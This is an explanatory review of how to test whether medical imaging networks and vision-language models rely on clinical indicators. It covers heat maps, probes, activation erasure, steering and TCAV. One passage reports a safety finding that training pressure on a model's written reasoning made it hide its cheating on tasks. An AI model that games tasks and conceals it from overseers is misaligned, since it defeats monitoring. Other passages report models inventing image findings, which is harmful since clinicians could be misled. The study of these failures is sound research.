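A heat map that highlights a tag in the corner of the image is more informative than one that highlights the knee, because the corner contains none of the knee's indicators. So if heat maps describe the network at all, they are better for raising the suspicion that it relied on something other than those indicators than for ruling that out.

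### Does the map depend on the network?

In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed a simple test of that condition. If a heat map describes what a network has learned, it should change when random numbers replace the learned weights. They took Inception v3, a large network trained on everyday photographs, and randomised its layers one after another, starting from the output. At each stage they compared the new heat maps with the originals, by eye and with several measures of similarity.

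Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed as the network's layers were randomised, but Guided Backpropagation maps hardly changed until the randomisation reached the lowest layers. Guided Backpropagation follows the gradient backwards but drops negative values at every step. This produces crisp pictures that look much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without any training in diagnosis.

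In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images. Their network memorised the shuffled labels for more than 95% of the images, but it can't have learned anything about what the images showed. Guided Backpropagation still gave maps similar to those for a network trained on the correct labels. On an X-ray, such a map would trace the bones, and a doctor could easily find it convincing.

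Defenders of heat maps have disputed the result that Adebayo's team reported. Mukund Sundararajan and Ankur Taly argued in 2018 that it came partly from how the team compared the maps. The comparison ignored whether a pixel counted for or against the answer, and for Integrated Gradients it included pixels that the method automatically scores as zero. After correcting for both, they found no correlation between the maps of the trained and the random network. Gal Yona and Daniel Greenfeld argued in 2021 that the choice of tasks had distorted the test. If the object fills the same part of every picture, maps from very different networks may agree because there is nothing else to highlight.

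In 2023 Alexander Binder, Lapuschkin and colleagues raised a more technical objection. When the upper layers are random, the lower layers still pass up strong activations from the same parts of the image, and these tend to affect the output most. Even a perfect map should therefore partly resemble the original map. They also showed that uninformative, noisy maps do well on the test, so a good result is weak evidence that a map is accurate.

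These replies show that the test shouldn't be used to rank methods. They defend Guided Backpropagation less well, because they don't explain why it is insensitive to the labels. A method that passes the test can also be misleading in other ways, as the gradient map of the five-millimetre spur was.

Another kind of test removes the parts of the image that the map marks as important and checks whether the score falls. Munroe and colleagues describe a version that removes patches of 4 by 4 pixels, starting with the most highlighted. This comes closer to testing what the network used, but an image with missing patches is unlike anything in the training data, so the score may fall for that reason alone.

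### Finding a shortcut that nobody suspects

Lapuschkin's team could read the tag once the heat map highlighted it. In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues asked whether explanations would also help someone who didn't know what to look for. They added artificial signals that predicted the label to training images, including medical X-rays, and confirmed that the resulting networks relied on these signals. Some signals were visible marks, and one was a blur of the background. They then tested heat maps, concept activation methods and a method that lists the training examples that most influenced a prediction.

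None of the three was effective when the user didn't know the signal in advance, and the blur was especially hard to find. A blur has no specific location, so a heat map can't single it out. The heat maps also gave false alarms, highlighting a signal in networks that didn't rely on it. This makes heat maps less useful even for raising suspicion, since a network may not use a tag that the map highlights.

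In 2022, Adriel Saporta and colleagues compared heat maps with radiologists' outlines of ten kinds of abnormality on chest X-rays. A separate group of radiologists outlined the same abnormalities to show how well people agree. The team generated heat maps with seven methods and measured how much each map overlapped with the outline and whether its brightest point fell inside. Grad-CAM generally did best, but all seven methods did significantly worse than the second group of radiologists. The gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists was widest for small abnormalities and those with complicated shapes.

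This is a good reason not to use heat maps to show doctors where a disease is. It is weaker evidence about whether the maps show what the network relied on, because a map that misses the outline might be wrong about the network or might correctly show that the network was responding to something else. Even perfect overlap wouldn't show which property the network used, because many properties share a location. Grad-CAM's maps overlapped the outlines better when the network was more confident, which suggests that some of the misses came from the network and not just from the heat-map method.

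### What clinicians made of heat maps

Heat maps are even harder to judge when doctors have no indicators of their own to compare them with. For example, doctors can't tell a patient's sex from an electrocardiogram, the trace of the heart's electrical activity, but networks can predict it. In *Usefulness of Heat Map Explanations for Deep-Learning-Based Electrocardiogram Analysis*, Storås, Andersen and colleagues (2023) trained a network that did this with 74% accuracy on new recordings. They made 919 Grad-CAM maps of correct predictions and asked two physicians to examine a sample of the maps for any feature that could explain the predictions.

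Neither physician found a part of the waveform that the maps consistently highlighted. They expected the maps to highlight a useful feature at the same point in every heartbeat, but the maps usually didn't. Afterwards, they had less confidence in the network.

The maps for women were mostly dark (93.3%, against 60% for men). The physicians suggested that the network had learned patterns typical of men and output "female" when those patterns were absent. If so, Grad-CAM had little to highlight for women, because a missing pattern has no location in the image. The same problem would arise with a healthy knee, which gets grade 0 because nothing is wrong with it.

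An earlier study using the same heat-map method found that a network relied on the downward slope of the main spike in each heartbeat. Storås and colleagues think their own disappointing result was more likely due to the explanation method than to the network. The physicians suspected the network might be reacting to noise in poor recordings. The maps couldn't show whether it was, so the physicians' loss of confidence may have been reasonable.

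Two physicians are a small sample, but small samples are normal in this field. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. The median study had ten clinicians, and the reviewers rated 31 studies at high risk of bias. Thirty-seven studies tested heat maps or similar methods, while only six tested concept-based explanations, which explain a prediction in terms of clinical features such as anatomical landmarks.

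Clinicians often said that they understood and trusted heat maps, but the better studies found little effect on their decisions. In one, 35 neurosurgeons diagnosed brain scans with 82.5% accuracy on their own, 87.7% with a network's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant. In an emergency department, 45 physicians received predictions with Grad-CAM maps during routine work and didn't change their diagnoses.

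In the limited evidence available, concept-based explanations did better than heat maps. In a study across six hospitals, 46 clinicians found such explanations of ultrasound images useful in roughly three quarters of cases. In each of two studies of prostate scans, ten radiologists either found lesions no better with heat maps or rated the heat maps poorly. In a third prostate study, seven radiologists who used interactive concept-based explanations scored the scans more accurately. The studies differed in other ways too, so the type of explanation may not account for the whole difference in results.

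Another study in the review gives a reason not to treat this as evidence of faithfulness. Six clinicians who saw scores for individual concepts, along with typical examples, became more confident in the network's wrong predictions as well as its right ones. Ud Din and colleagues measured how explanations affect clinicians, not whether the explanations are faithful.

### When the model writes the explanation

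A written explanation can name the property that a heat map leaves out. Vision-language models take images and text as input and answer in text, so they can write "marked narrowing with large osteophytes" before giving a grade. That explanation is faithful only if the model got the findings from the image and its grade depends on them. Recent studies have tested both conditions.

A model can describe visual details without having received an image. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models from late 2025 about images without supplying them. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time, and most did so 90% to 100% of the time when the prompt included instructions common in model testing. When repeatedly asked for diagnoses from missing scans and photographs, Gemini 3 Pro tended to report disease, including melanomas and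 heart attacks.

Four of these models also kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy on standard tests of visual understanding without images. Asadi and colleagues then trained a small text-only model on the questions from a chest X-ray test, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same test, it beat the leading models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. Its explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference explanations.

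So neither a correct answer nor a convincing list of findings shows that a model used the image. But the images did improve the models' accuracy, so the experiments don't show that models ignore images when they have them.

In *Trick-or-Treat*, Banerjee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested newer models with the images present. They paired 40 real chest X-rays with artificial photographs of a patient's skin, hands or face. In the mismatched pairs, the photograph showed something that didn't support the disease suggested by the X-ray, such as ordinary acne beside an X-ray compatible with chickenpox pneumonia. The table gives the share of these photographs in which each model reported a significant abnormality that wasn't there.

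| Model | Photograph alone | With the mismatched X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 25% | 45% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 37.5% | 57.5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 35% | 45% |

The invented findings tended to fit the X-ray. GPT-6 Astra correctly described pale-yellow nail polish when given only the photograph. When also given an X-ray that suggested yellow nail syndrome, it reported discoloured, thickened nails. The increase was statistically significant for the first two models and for all three together, but not for Gemini 4 Argon alone. Another AI model scored the descriptions and may have misjudged some individual errors.

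A doctor who reads "thickened, discoloured nails" in a model's explanation would count it as separate evidence for the diagnosis. If the X-ray produced both the diagnosis and the description of the nails, the doctor has counted the X-ray twice. A defender could still say that good doctors also use the X-ray to interpret an ambiguous rash, and the models did make fewer errors when the two images matched.

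The second link, from the findings to the answer, looks stronger. Bhowal and Mahanta (2026), in *Position, Not Provenance*, changed one finding in a model's written reasoning, for example from present to absent, and checked whether the answer changed to match. They tested two fairly small medical models, LLaVA-Med and MedGemma, on yes-or-no and other closed questions about scans. When they inserted the altered reasoning as if the model had just written it, LLaVA-Med's answer followed the change in 73.5% of cases and MedGemma's in 61.6%. When they reworded the reasoning without changing any finding, at most 3.3% of answers changed.

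The result depended heavily on how the researchers presented the altered text. When they presented it as outside evidence, LLaVA-Med followed it in only 33.3% of cases. When they inserted it as the model's own text, the answers followed most changes in whether a finding was present (86.0% and 74.3%), but far fewer changes between left and right (17.2% and 47.4%).

Bhowal and Mahanta conclude that the stated reasoning drives the answer in most cases, but that may be true only in a limited sense. LLaVA-Med's reasoning averaged about eleven words, and one example reads "the cardiac silhouette appears to be enlarged in the image". If the question is whether the heart is enlarged, changing that sentence comes close to changing the answer itself, and a model could pass the test by copying the altered text. The test also doesn't show what the model based the original sentence on. When the researchers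 replaced the scan with a plain grey picture, both models followed the altered text more often.

*S-Chain* (2025) proposes an extra training term that ties a medical model's written reasoning to the image regions it refers to. But training on the written reasoning can also make it less informative. Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), describes a small training run that put direct pressure on what a model wrote in its reasoning. The model wrote less about cheating on its tasks, but the share of its cheating that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A medical model trained this way might likewise stop mentioning the tag in the corner of an X-ray while still relying on it.

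## If an indicator can be read from the network's activations, is it being used?

Heat maps and written explanations often don't show clearly which indicators a network has found. Researchers can also check whether a particular indicator can be read from the network's activations. They usually do this with a probe, a simple model like the one Koh and colleagues used to recover radiologists' indicators from their end-to-end knee network.

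### How to train and score a probe

To build a probe for bone spurs, a researcher needs X-rays that radiologists have marked for spurs. She saves the finished network's activations $h$ at a chosen layer for each film and fits a small model such as

$$P(\text{spur}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where $w$ holds one weight per activation, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. She fits $w$ and $b$ on some of the films and scores the probe on the rest, by accuracy or AUC. The weights $w$ also define a direction in the space of activations, and the probe's score rises as $h$ moves that way. A cheaper way to find such a direction is to subtract the average activations of films without spurs from the average of films with them.

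A probe's accuracy means little without a baseline. If 80% of the films show no spur, a probe that always outputs "no spur" is right 80% of the time. Even a probe that beats the baseline may not show that the network computed the indicator. With enough adjustable weights, the probe can memorise its examples or compute the indicator itself from raw details still present in the activations.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a way to check whether a probe's accuracy comes from memorisation. The paper studied probes that recover a word's part of speech from a language model. In the control task, every word in the vocabulary gets a random label, which it keeps wherever it appears. Because the labels are random, a probe can only learn them by memorising which word got which. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its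 accuracy on the control task. For part of speech, linear probes were more selective than probes with a hidden layer, and about as accurate. A control task for knee films could give each patient a random label and test the probe on other films of the same patients.

Barez and colleagues also recommend comparing the result with that of a probe trained on random representations. Even an untrained network's activations retain much of the information in the image, so a probe may find the indicator there.

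### Reading a spur off a tag

These checks don't solve the problem that matters most for diagnosis. Take the hospital where a tag matches the disease label in 95% of cases and a bone spur matches it in 90%, and suppose that a network computes only the tag. A probe can still answer "spur" whenever the tag is present. It is right when the tag and the spur both match the label, and also when both fail to match it:

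$$0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.05 = 0.86$$

A probe can therefore decode spurs with 86% accuracy from a network that never responds to a spur. The control task doesn't reveal this problem, because random patient labels are unrelated to the tag. A control probe would score about 50%, and the resulting selectivity of 36 points would look excellent.

A stricter control is to shuffle the real spur labels among films with the same tag status. The share of tagged films labelled as having a spur stays at 86%, so a probe that reads only the tag does equally well on the real and the shuffled labels. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a control of this kind. Its probes predict whether an internal state from a language model's step-by-step reasoning will recover the right answer when transplanted into another run. Earlier states succeed more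 often, so a probe could do well by reading only a state's position. When the labels were shuffled among states at the same position, the real probes kept an average AUC advantage of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another, so they were reading more than position. Researchers can use this control on X-rays only if they know which stand-ins to hold fixed, and they may not have thought of the tag.

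A probe can pick up the tag even if the network represents spurs. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, gives a simple argument that also applies to knee films. Suppose one probe scores a film 1 if it has a spur and 0 if it doesn't, and a second gives the same score plus 0.5 if the film has a tag. Under the second probe, every film with a spur scores at least 1 and every film without one scores at most 0.5, so both probes have a perfect AUC. But removing the tag changes only the second probe's score.

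Klein found the same thing in practice with restaurant reviews. The probes were meant to measure opinions of the service, but in 90% of the training reviews these matched opinions of the food. Klein compared the probes whose accuracy was statistically equivalent to the best. In one language model, rewriting only the comments about food moved these probes' "service" scores by 54% to 83% of the gap between good and bad service. The effect was much smaller when the training reviews had no such correlation. Removing the correlation from training data is harder for arthritis, because spurs and narrowing usually advance together.

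### Action units and chess concepts

Most of the evidence that networks learn human indicators without being trained to is that the indicators can be decoded from their activations. Some of the earliest evidence comes from work on faces. Psychologists break facial expressions down into action units, each the movement of a particular group of muscles, such as wrinkling the nose or pulling up the corners of the lips.

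Khorrami, Paine and Huang (2015), in *Do Deep Neural Networks Learn Facial Action Units When Doing Expression Recognition?*, trained a small network on faces labelled only with emotions. It reached 95.1% accuracy across eight classes. They then picked 10 of the 256 filters (learned pattern detectors) in its third layer. For each filter and each action unit (a coded facial movement), they compared the filter's strongest responses to faces with and without that movement. They measured the difference with KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. For most of the ten filters, the action unit with the largest divergence matched the part of the face the filter seemed to respond to. Three filters matched the lip corner puller, which makes a smile.

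This is suggestive, but every filter has some action unit that matches it best. People pull up the corners of their lips in almost every smile, so a filter that responded to anything else typical of happy faces could have matched the same unit. The pictures of what each filter responded to came from Guided Backpropagation, which can draw convincing outlines even for a network that has learned nothing useful. Khorrami and colleagues also didn't change a filter's response to see whether the predicted emotion changed, which would have tested whether the network used that filter.

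Prajod, Schiller and colleagues studied what happens to these indicators when the label changes, in *Do Deep Neural Networks Forget Facial Action Units?* (2021). They trained a larger network on 273,269 faces labelled with emotions, then retrained all of its layers on 900 images to detect pain. Dimples are a sign of contempt and raised upper eyelids a sign of surprise, but neither is a typical sign of pain. After the retraining, the network's features were less useful for recognising contempt and surprise. Differences between heat maps suggested that the network relied less on dimples and eyelids, so the team trained linear probes for both. They scored the probes by F1, which combines the share of flagged faces that have the indicator with the share of faces with the indicator that the probe flags. A perfect probe scores 100%.

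| Action unit | F1 before retraining for pain | F1 after |
|---|---|---|
| Dimples | 74.13% | 72.41% |
| Raised upper eyelids | 84.36% | 83.87% |

Prajod and colleagues conclude that the network had partly forgotten both units. The differences are statistically significant but tiny, and the very low p-values come from 500 repeated splits of the same images. I would put more weight on how much information remained. After the network was retrained on pain, a probe could still find dimples almost as well as before, even though dimples aren't a recognised indicator of pain. Much of that information may be left over from the earlier training, but without an intervention we can't rule out that the pain network used it.

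AlphaZero is a cleaner case of learning without human help. It learns chess by playing against itself and sees no human games. Its network is trained to predict who will win and which moves AlphaZero's search will favour. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath and colleagues, 2021) used linear probes with few non-zero weights to look for a broad range of human chess concepts, and found evidence that the network acquired many of them as it trained. Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) later taught four grandmasters concepts from AlphaZero that appeared to be new to people.

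McGrath and colleagues state that their probes measure correlation, not causation. It is still quite plausible that AlphaZero uses something like king safety, because a king in danger affects who wins, and a chessboard has no incidental cue like the hospital tag in the corner of a medical image. But some concepts, such as how many pieces each side has left, are easy to compute from the board, so a probe might recover them from any network that preserves its input.

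### Erasing an indicator

To test use, researchers have to change the activations and see what happens to the output. One option is to erase the indicator. If $w$ is the probe's direction, a program replaces $h$ with

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

which removes the part of $h$ that lies along $w$ and keeps the rest. With only two activations, $h = (3, 4)$ and $w = (1, 0)$, the result is $(0, 4)$. The old probe now gives every film the same score. A new probe might still find the indicator along another direction, so the program trains one, erases its direction too, and repeats until linear probes do no better than always guessing the commonest answer.

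Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, applied this to BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. They erased six linguistic properties, one at a time, and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. Removing any part of the activations can make predictions worse, so they also tried removing the same number of random directions. The table shows four of the properties.

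| Erased property | Probe accuracy | Accuracy of guessing the commonest answer | Word prediction before | After erasing the property | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 92.3% | 31.8% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5% | 86.1% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.0% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

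A probe could easily find where phrases started and ended, but erasing that information did not hurt the network's performance. Across the six properties, the probe's accuracy had almost no relation to how much erasing the property hurt performance (a rank correlation of about 0.09), though six properties are too few to infer much about the general pattern.

The phrase result also depends on the set-up. In these runs, BERT could see the word it was predicting. When the word was hidden, as it usually is in BERT's training, erasing information about phrase ends lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.3%. So BERT may use phrase boundaries a little when it has to work out a missing word.

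Erasure can also make an unused indicator look important. In the tag-only network, the direction a probe finds for spurs is the direction of the tag. Erasing it would cut the network's accuracy from 95% to 50%, while erasing a random direction would usually reduce accuracy much less. A researcher could easily conclude that the diagnosis depended on spurs.

Elazar and colleagues use a second control that would expose this mistake. They give the model the erased property as an explicit input, retrain the later layers, and check whether accuracy recovers. Given the true spur labels, the hospital network would recover only to 90%, because the erasure removed the tag and the spur can't fully replace it. In BERT, adding back the part of speech fully restored word prediction accuracy, but adding back each word's grammatical relation to the rest of the sentence restored it only to 73.8%, compared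 with 94.1% before the erasure. That erasure had removed 738 directions, and removing 738 random ones reduced accuracy almost as much.

*Amnesic Probing* therefore gives good evidence that BERT uses part of speech, but much weaker evidence about grammatical relations. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) reproduces the overall findings and proposes two erasure methods that should remove the target information more precisely.

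A network may use an indicator even if erasing it doesn't change the network's behaviour. Barez and colleagues point out that a second copy of the information, or another route through the network, can preserve the behaviour. For example, a knee grader that represented narrowing twice could lose either copy and still give the same grades.

### Swapping activations

Erasure tests whether a network needs the part of its activations that lies along a direction, and swapping tests whether that part is enough to change the answer. Swapping uses two films that are alike except that one shows a spur. A program runs the network on the film with the spur and saves the part of the activations along the probe's direction. It then runs the network on the other film, replaces the corresponding part with the saved one, and lets the computation continue. If the predicted grade rises, the network uses something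 along that direction at that layer. The films have to match in other respects because, if only one has a tag, the swap may also transfer information about the tag.

Huang and Chang swapped whole sets of activations in their shape-counting network. As described earlier, what a probe could read from a patch didn't match what the answer depended on. The result was similar for the summary set, from which the network computes its answer. By the middle layers, probes could read the count from the summary with about 90% accuracy, but replacing the summary changed the answer only when it was done in the final layers.

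Their tentative explanation is that the middle layers are still writing information from the patches into the summary, so a transplanted summary doesn't last. A failed swap is therefore evidence about only one place in the network, and the same information may matter elsewhere.

The patches in the middle layers are a bigger problem for probing, because swapping them changed the answer even though probes did poorly on them. Elazar and colleagues assume that a model can't use information if a probe for it does no better than chance. That may be true of an ideal probe, but a linear one can miss information that the network uses in another form. The patches also seem to have carried only a rough version of the count. When Huang and Chang inserted a shape's activations from a picture with three shapes into a picture with one, the answer rose to two but never reached three. They saw the same general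 pattern in 20 pairs of pictures, all with one trained network.

### Sparse autoencoders

Probes work only for indicators that somebody has already labelled. Looking at activations one by one isn't a good alternative, because a network can represent more features than it has activations, which is known as superposition. Each activation therefore helps represent several unrelated features.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate them. It turns each list of activations $x$ into a much longer list $z$, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then rebuilds the original:

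$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d\, z + b_d$$

TopK keeps the largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the weights to bring $\hat{x}$ as close as possible to $x$. Because only a few entries can be nonzero at a time, researchers hope that each one will represent a single recurring pattern. They then look at the inputs that activate an entry most strongly and try to name it.

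*CADENCE* (Duan, Naik and colleagues, 2026) used an autoencoder to rewrite the activations of a model that reads electrocardiograms. The model produces 768 activations for each tenth of a second of each of the twelve leads, and the autoencoder turned these into 8,192 entries, with about 128 active at a time. One entry responded to a single premature heartbeat in an otherwise regular recording. Another responded to the trembling baseline between beats in atrial fibrillation, which is the sign a cardiologist would look for. Averaged over 16 diagnoses, the best entry for each had an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.78 for the best original activation. Part of that gain may come from choosing from more than ten times as many candidates.

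Duan and colleagues also tested the effect of removing an entry. They trained a linear predictor on the model's activations, found the entry that contributed most to its output, and set that entry to zero on 80 recordings. For one disorder of the heart's electrical conduction, the log-odds fell by 0.62. Doing the same to a random entry, or to an entry for a different condition, had no effect.

The experiment shows what a probe relies on, but it doesn't prove that the model uses the indicator. The probe is a predictor that the researchers added to a model trained by self-supervision, which had no diagnosis of its own to change. Because the predictor is linear, removing its largest contributor has to lower its output, more or less by arithmetic.

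In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) told the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to respond deceptively to factual statements, and it replied "True" or "False". An existing probe could read truth from its activations. The researchers ranked 16,384 features from a sparse autoencoder in two ways, by how closely each lined up with the probe's direction and by how sensitive the model's answer was to it. The top 100 features in each ranking had 12 in common. That is far more than chance would give, but the probe and the answer still depended mostly on different features.

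They then removed features and counted how many answers flipped. Removing features from both lists flipped 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. On statements they hadn't used to choose the features, the gap was smaller, and the three rates were 12.2%, 8.5% and 1.0%.

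The shared features had an advantage, because Tiwari and colleagues had chosen them partly for their estimated influence on the answer. The probe-only features also had some effect. But the experiment shows that the features with the most weight in a successful probe can be a poor guide to what drives the decision.

### Steering a radiology model

A third kind of intervention, steering, adds a direction to the activations:

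$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$$

Here $v$ is the direction for an indicator and $\alpha$ sets the strength. If the network uses the indicator, adding $v$ should make it behave as though the indicator were present, and subtracting $v$ should do the opposite.

Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues tried this in July 2026 with Harrison.Rad 1.5, their model that drafts radiology reports from X-rays (*Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report*). They first computed a direction for each of 17 chest findings by subtracting average activations. On new films, the directions separated cases with and without the finding with a mean AUC of 0.873, ranging from 0.776 for fluid around the lungs to 0.999 for a curved spine. For 24 findings in bones and joints, the mean AUC was 0.895.

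They then took films without a given finding, added or subtracted that finding's direction, and measured the change in the model's raw score (its logit) for the first piece of the finding's name. A finding counted as controllable both ways if the score fell when they subtracted the direction and rose at both strengths at which they added it. Only 8 of the 17 chest findings and 11 of the 24 bone and joint findings passed. The table gives four examples.

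| Finding | AUC | Change when subtracted | Change when added | Change when added at double strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacemaker | 0.956 | −2.18 | +5.86 | +7.61 |
| Partial lung collapse (atelectasis) | 0.785 | −4.44 | −7.44 | −7.63 |
| Joint space narrowing | 0.914 | −4.35 | +2.33 | +2.32 |
| Loose body in a joint | 0.999 | −3.89 | −3.75 | −3.70 |

A high AUC didn't reliably predict whether a finding would pass. The six most decodable chest findings all passed, but the four most decodable bone and joint findings all failed.

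Mall and colleagues classify the findings that failed as "subtractive", meaning that the model's use of them can at least be suppressed. I don't think the numbers support that for every finding. The score for atelectasis fell when they subtracted the direction and fell further when they added it. A general disturbance of the model could cause both drops. Some disturbance is likely, because at a strength of 1 the added vector is as large as a typical set of activations, and they don't report a comparison with random directions. Findings whose scores rose with one change and fell with the other are better evidence, since a general disturbance wouldn't explain that as easily.

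Even for those, a changed score for a piece of a word is weaker evidence than a changed diagnosis. The first piece of "joint space narrowing" is probably "joint", which also begins "joint effusion" and "joint replacement", so a higher score for it needn't mean the model would report narrowing. Mall and colleagues say that any attempt to induce the findings that failed should be checked against the text the model generates, and they call their methods exploratory. This is also a company's analysis of its own product.

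The model is an imperfect test of what networks learn from diagnosis labels, because it learned from about 6.5 million imaging studies with radiology reports and questions that named findings as well as diagnoses. This text could mention joint space narrowing directly, so finding narrowing in the model's activations is unsurprising.

For arthritis, the most useful experiment would be to add the direction for narrowing and see whether the model becomes more likely to diagnose osteoarthritis. Mall and colleagues don't report one. The result would be hard to interpret because the directions for narrowing and osteoarthritis have a cosine similarity of 0.82, where 1 would mean identical directions, so adding one largely adds the other. Researchers would first have to remove the part of the narrowing direction that lies along the osteoarthritis direction, leaving about 57% of its length. If adding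 the remainder still changed the diagnosis, that would be much better evidence that the model was using narrowing to reach it.

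## What do tests of sensitivity to named concepts find?

Steering adds a direction to a network's activations and records how the output changes. Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) uses calculus to work out how the score for a diagnosis would change if the activations moved a tiny distance towards an indicator. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method, which needs only the trained network and some example images. Researchers have since used it in several medical studies to argue that networks rely on the same signs as doctors.

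### How TCAV works

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a network that grades photographs of the retina is sensitive to microaneurysms when it assigns grade 1. She collects images with and without microaneurysms, runs them through the network, and saves the activations $f(x)$ of each image $x$ at one layer. She then fits a linear classifier (a probe) to separate the activations of the two sets. The probe's weight vector, scaled to length 1, is the concept activation vector $v$.

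Next she takes images that doctors have labelled grade 1. For each image $x$, she computes the slope of the network's raw score (logit) for that grade, $h$, along the vector:

$$S(x) = \nabla h\big(f(x)\big) \cdot v$$

The TCAV score is the fraction of these images for which the slope is positive:

$$\text{TCAV} = \frac{\text{number of images with } S(x) > 0}{\text{number of images}}$$

For example, suppose a layer has only two activations, $v = (0.6, 0.8)$, and the gradients for four images are $(2, 1)$, $(1, -0.5)$, $(0.5, 0)$ and $(-1, 0.5)$. The slopes along $v$ are then 2.0, 0.2, 0.3 and −0.2. Three of the four are positive, so the score is 0.75. The slopes of 2.0 and 0.2 count equally, so a concept with a tiny positive effect on every image gets a perfect score.

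A score near 0 usually means that moving towards the concept lowers the logit on almost every image, not that the concept has no effect. A concept with no consistent effect should score about 0.5.

Any two sets of images give a vector, even two random sets. Kim and colleagues therefore refit the vector many times, typically 500, each time against a new set of random images. They keep a concept only if its average score differs significantly from 0.5.

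They also checked TCAV against networks whose behaviour they could measure in another way. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a word written on each picture, and varied how often the word was correct. Each network's accuracy on pictures without words showed how much it depended on the picture itself, and the TCAV scores closely matched this accuracy. When 50 people studied heat maps from two of the networks, they correctly judged which mattered more, the picture or the word, only 52% of the time, close to chance.

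This was a favourable case for TCAV because the researchers could make examples of a caption without its picture by shuffling all the other pixels. Shuffling the pixels in an image of a knee can't separate a bone spur from the arthritis that usually comes with it.

### Diabetic eye disease

Kim and colleagues also tested a network that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 (none) to 4 (the most severe). At grade 4, the scores were high for signs that doctors use to diagnose that grade and low for a sign that they don't. At grade 1, microaneurysms, the usual sign of mild disease, scored high, but so did a finding abbreviated as HMA, which is more typical of grade 2. The network also often graded grade 1 cases as grade 2. A doctor who saw the results said she would like to tell the network to give HMA less weight at grade 1.

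The HMA score may be a clue to the network's mistake, but it doesn't explain the mistake. TCAV uses the logit for one grade at a time, while the network's decision depends on how the logits compare. Suppose a small step towards HMA raises the grade 1 logit by 0.2 and the grade 2 logit by 1.0. HMA then counts as positive for grade 1, although it moves the decision towards grade 2. A researcher would have to compare the slopes for both grades to find out whether HMA contributes to the over-grading.

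Storås and Sundgaard (2024), in *Looking into Concept Explanation Methods for Diabetic Retinopathy Classification*, studied the same disease with a different network and six signs. Their network graded 81.2% of test images correctly, or 62.3% when every grade counted equally. For each sign, they used 45 images with it and 45 without, and repeated the analysis with 20 different sets of images without it. They balanced the other signs between the images with and without the sign being tested. The table shows which signs scored highest.

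| Grade | Signs with high TCAV scores | Comparison with doctors' criteria |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | microaneurysms | the only sign expected |
| 2 | IRMA (abnormal small vessels in the retina), soft exudates, microaneurysms | IRMA mainly belongs to grade 3 |
| 3 | microaneurysms, haemorrhages, hard and soft exudates, IRMA | all expected |
| 4 | new vessels, then hard exudates and haemorrhages | new vessels appear only at this grade |

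This time grade 1 matched, but grade 2 didn't, as IRMA ranked first for it. In both studies, the unexpected sign belongs to the next grade up. When Storås and Sundgaard inspected the images, they found IRMA in several labelled grade 2, so the network may have learned the link from its training labels. The network also graded several grade 3 images as grade 2. This study, too, has the problem of using one logit at a time.

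Storås and Sundgaard also repeated the analysis after cropping the example images to the area around each sign, and the ranking stayed the same. The vectors may already have captured the signs and not their surroundings, but the crops were at least 520 pixels on each side, so they removed very little from low-resolution images.

### Skin lesions

The closest match with doctors' criteria comes from dermatology. In *On Interpretability of Deep Learning based Skin Lesion Classifiers*, Lucieri, Bajwa and colleagues (2020) tested a network that another group had trained on 9,640 images to distinguish melanoma, naevi (ordinary moles) and seborrhoeic keratosis (a harmless growth). Dermatologists associate melanoma with signs such as irregular streaks, an uneven grid of pigment and a blue-whitish veil over the lesion. Regular streaks and an even grid suggest a mole.

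The team trained 20 vectors for each sign on different splits of 823 annotated images and compared their scores with those of 50 vectors trained on randomly labelled images. The signs of melanoma raised the melanoma score and lowered the naevus score, and the signs of a benign mole did the opposite. A second collection of 200 images showed the same pattern, but many of its concept classifiers did little better than chance, and the team dropped those with accuracy below 55%.

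Lucieri and colleagues conclude that the network uses disease-related concepts correctly. Their evidence does not fully support this, because all 823 images showed either a melanoma or a naevus. Dermatologists use irregular streaks as a criterion because streaks are more common in melanomas, so a classifier can partly detect streaks by detecting melanoma. Its vector then points partly from naevi towards melanomas, and moving along it would raise the melanoma score of almost any competent network, whatever features that network used.

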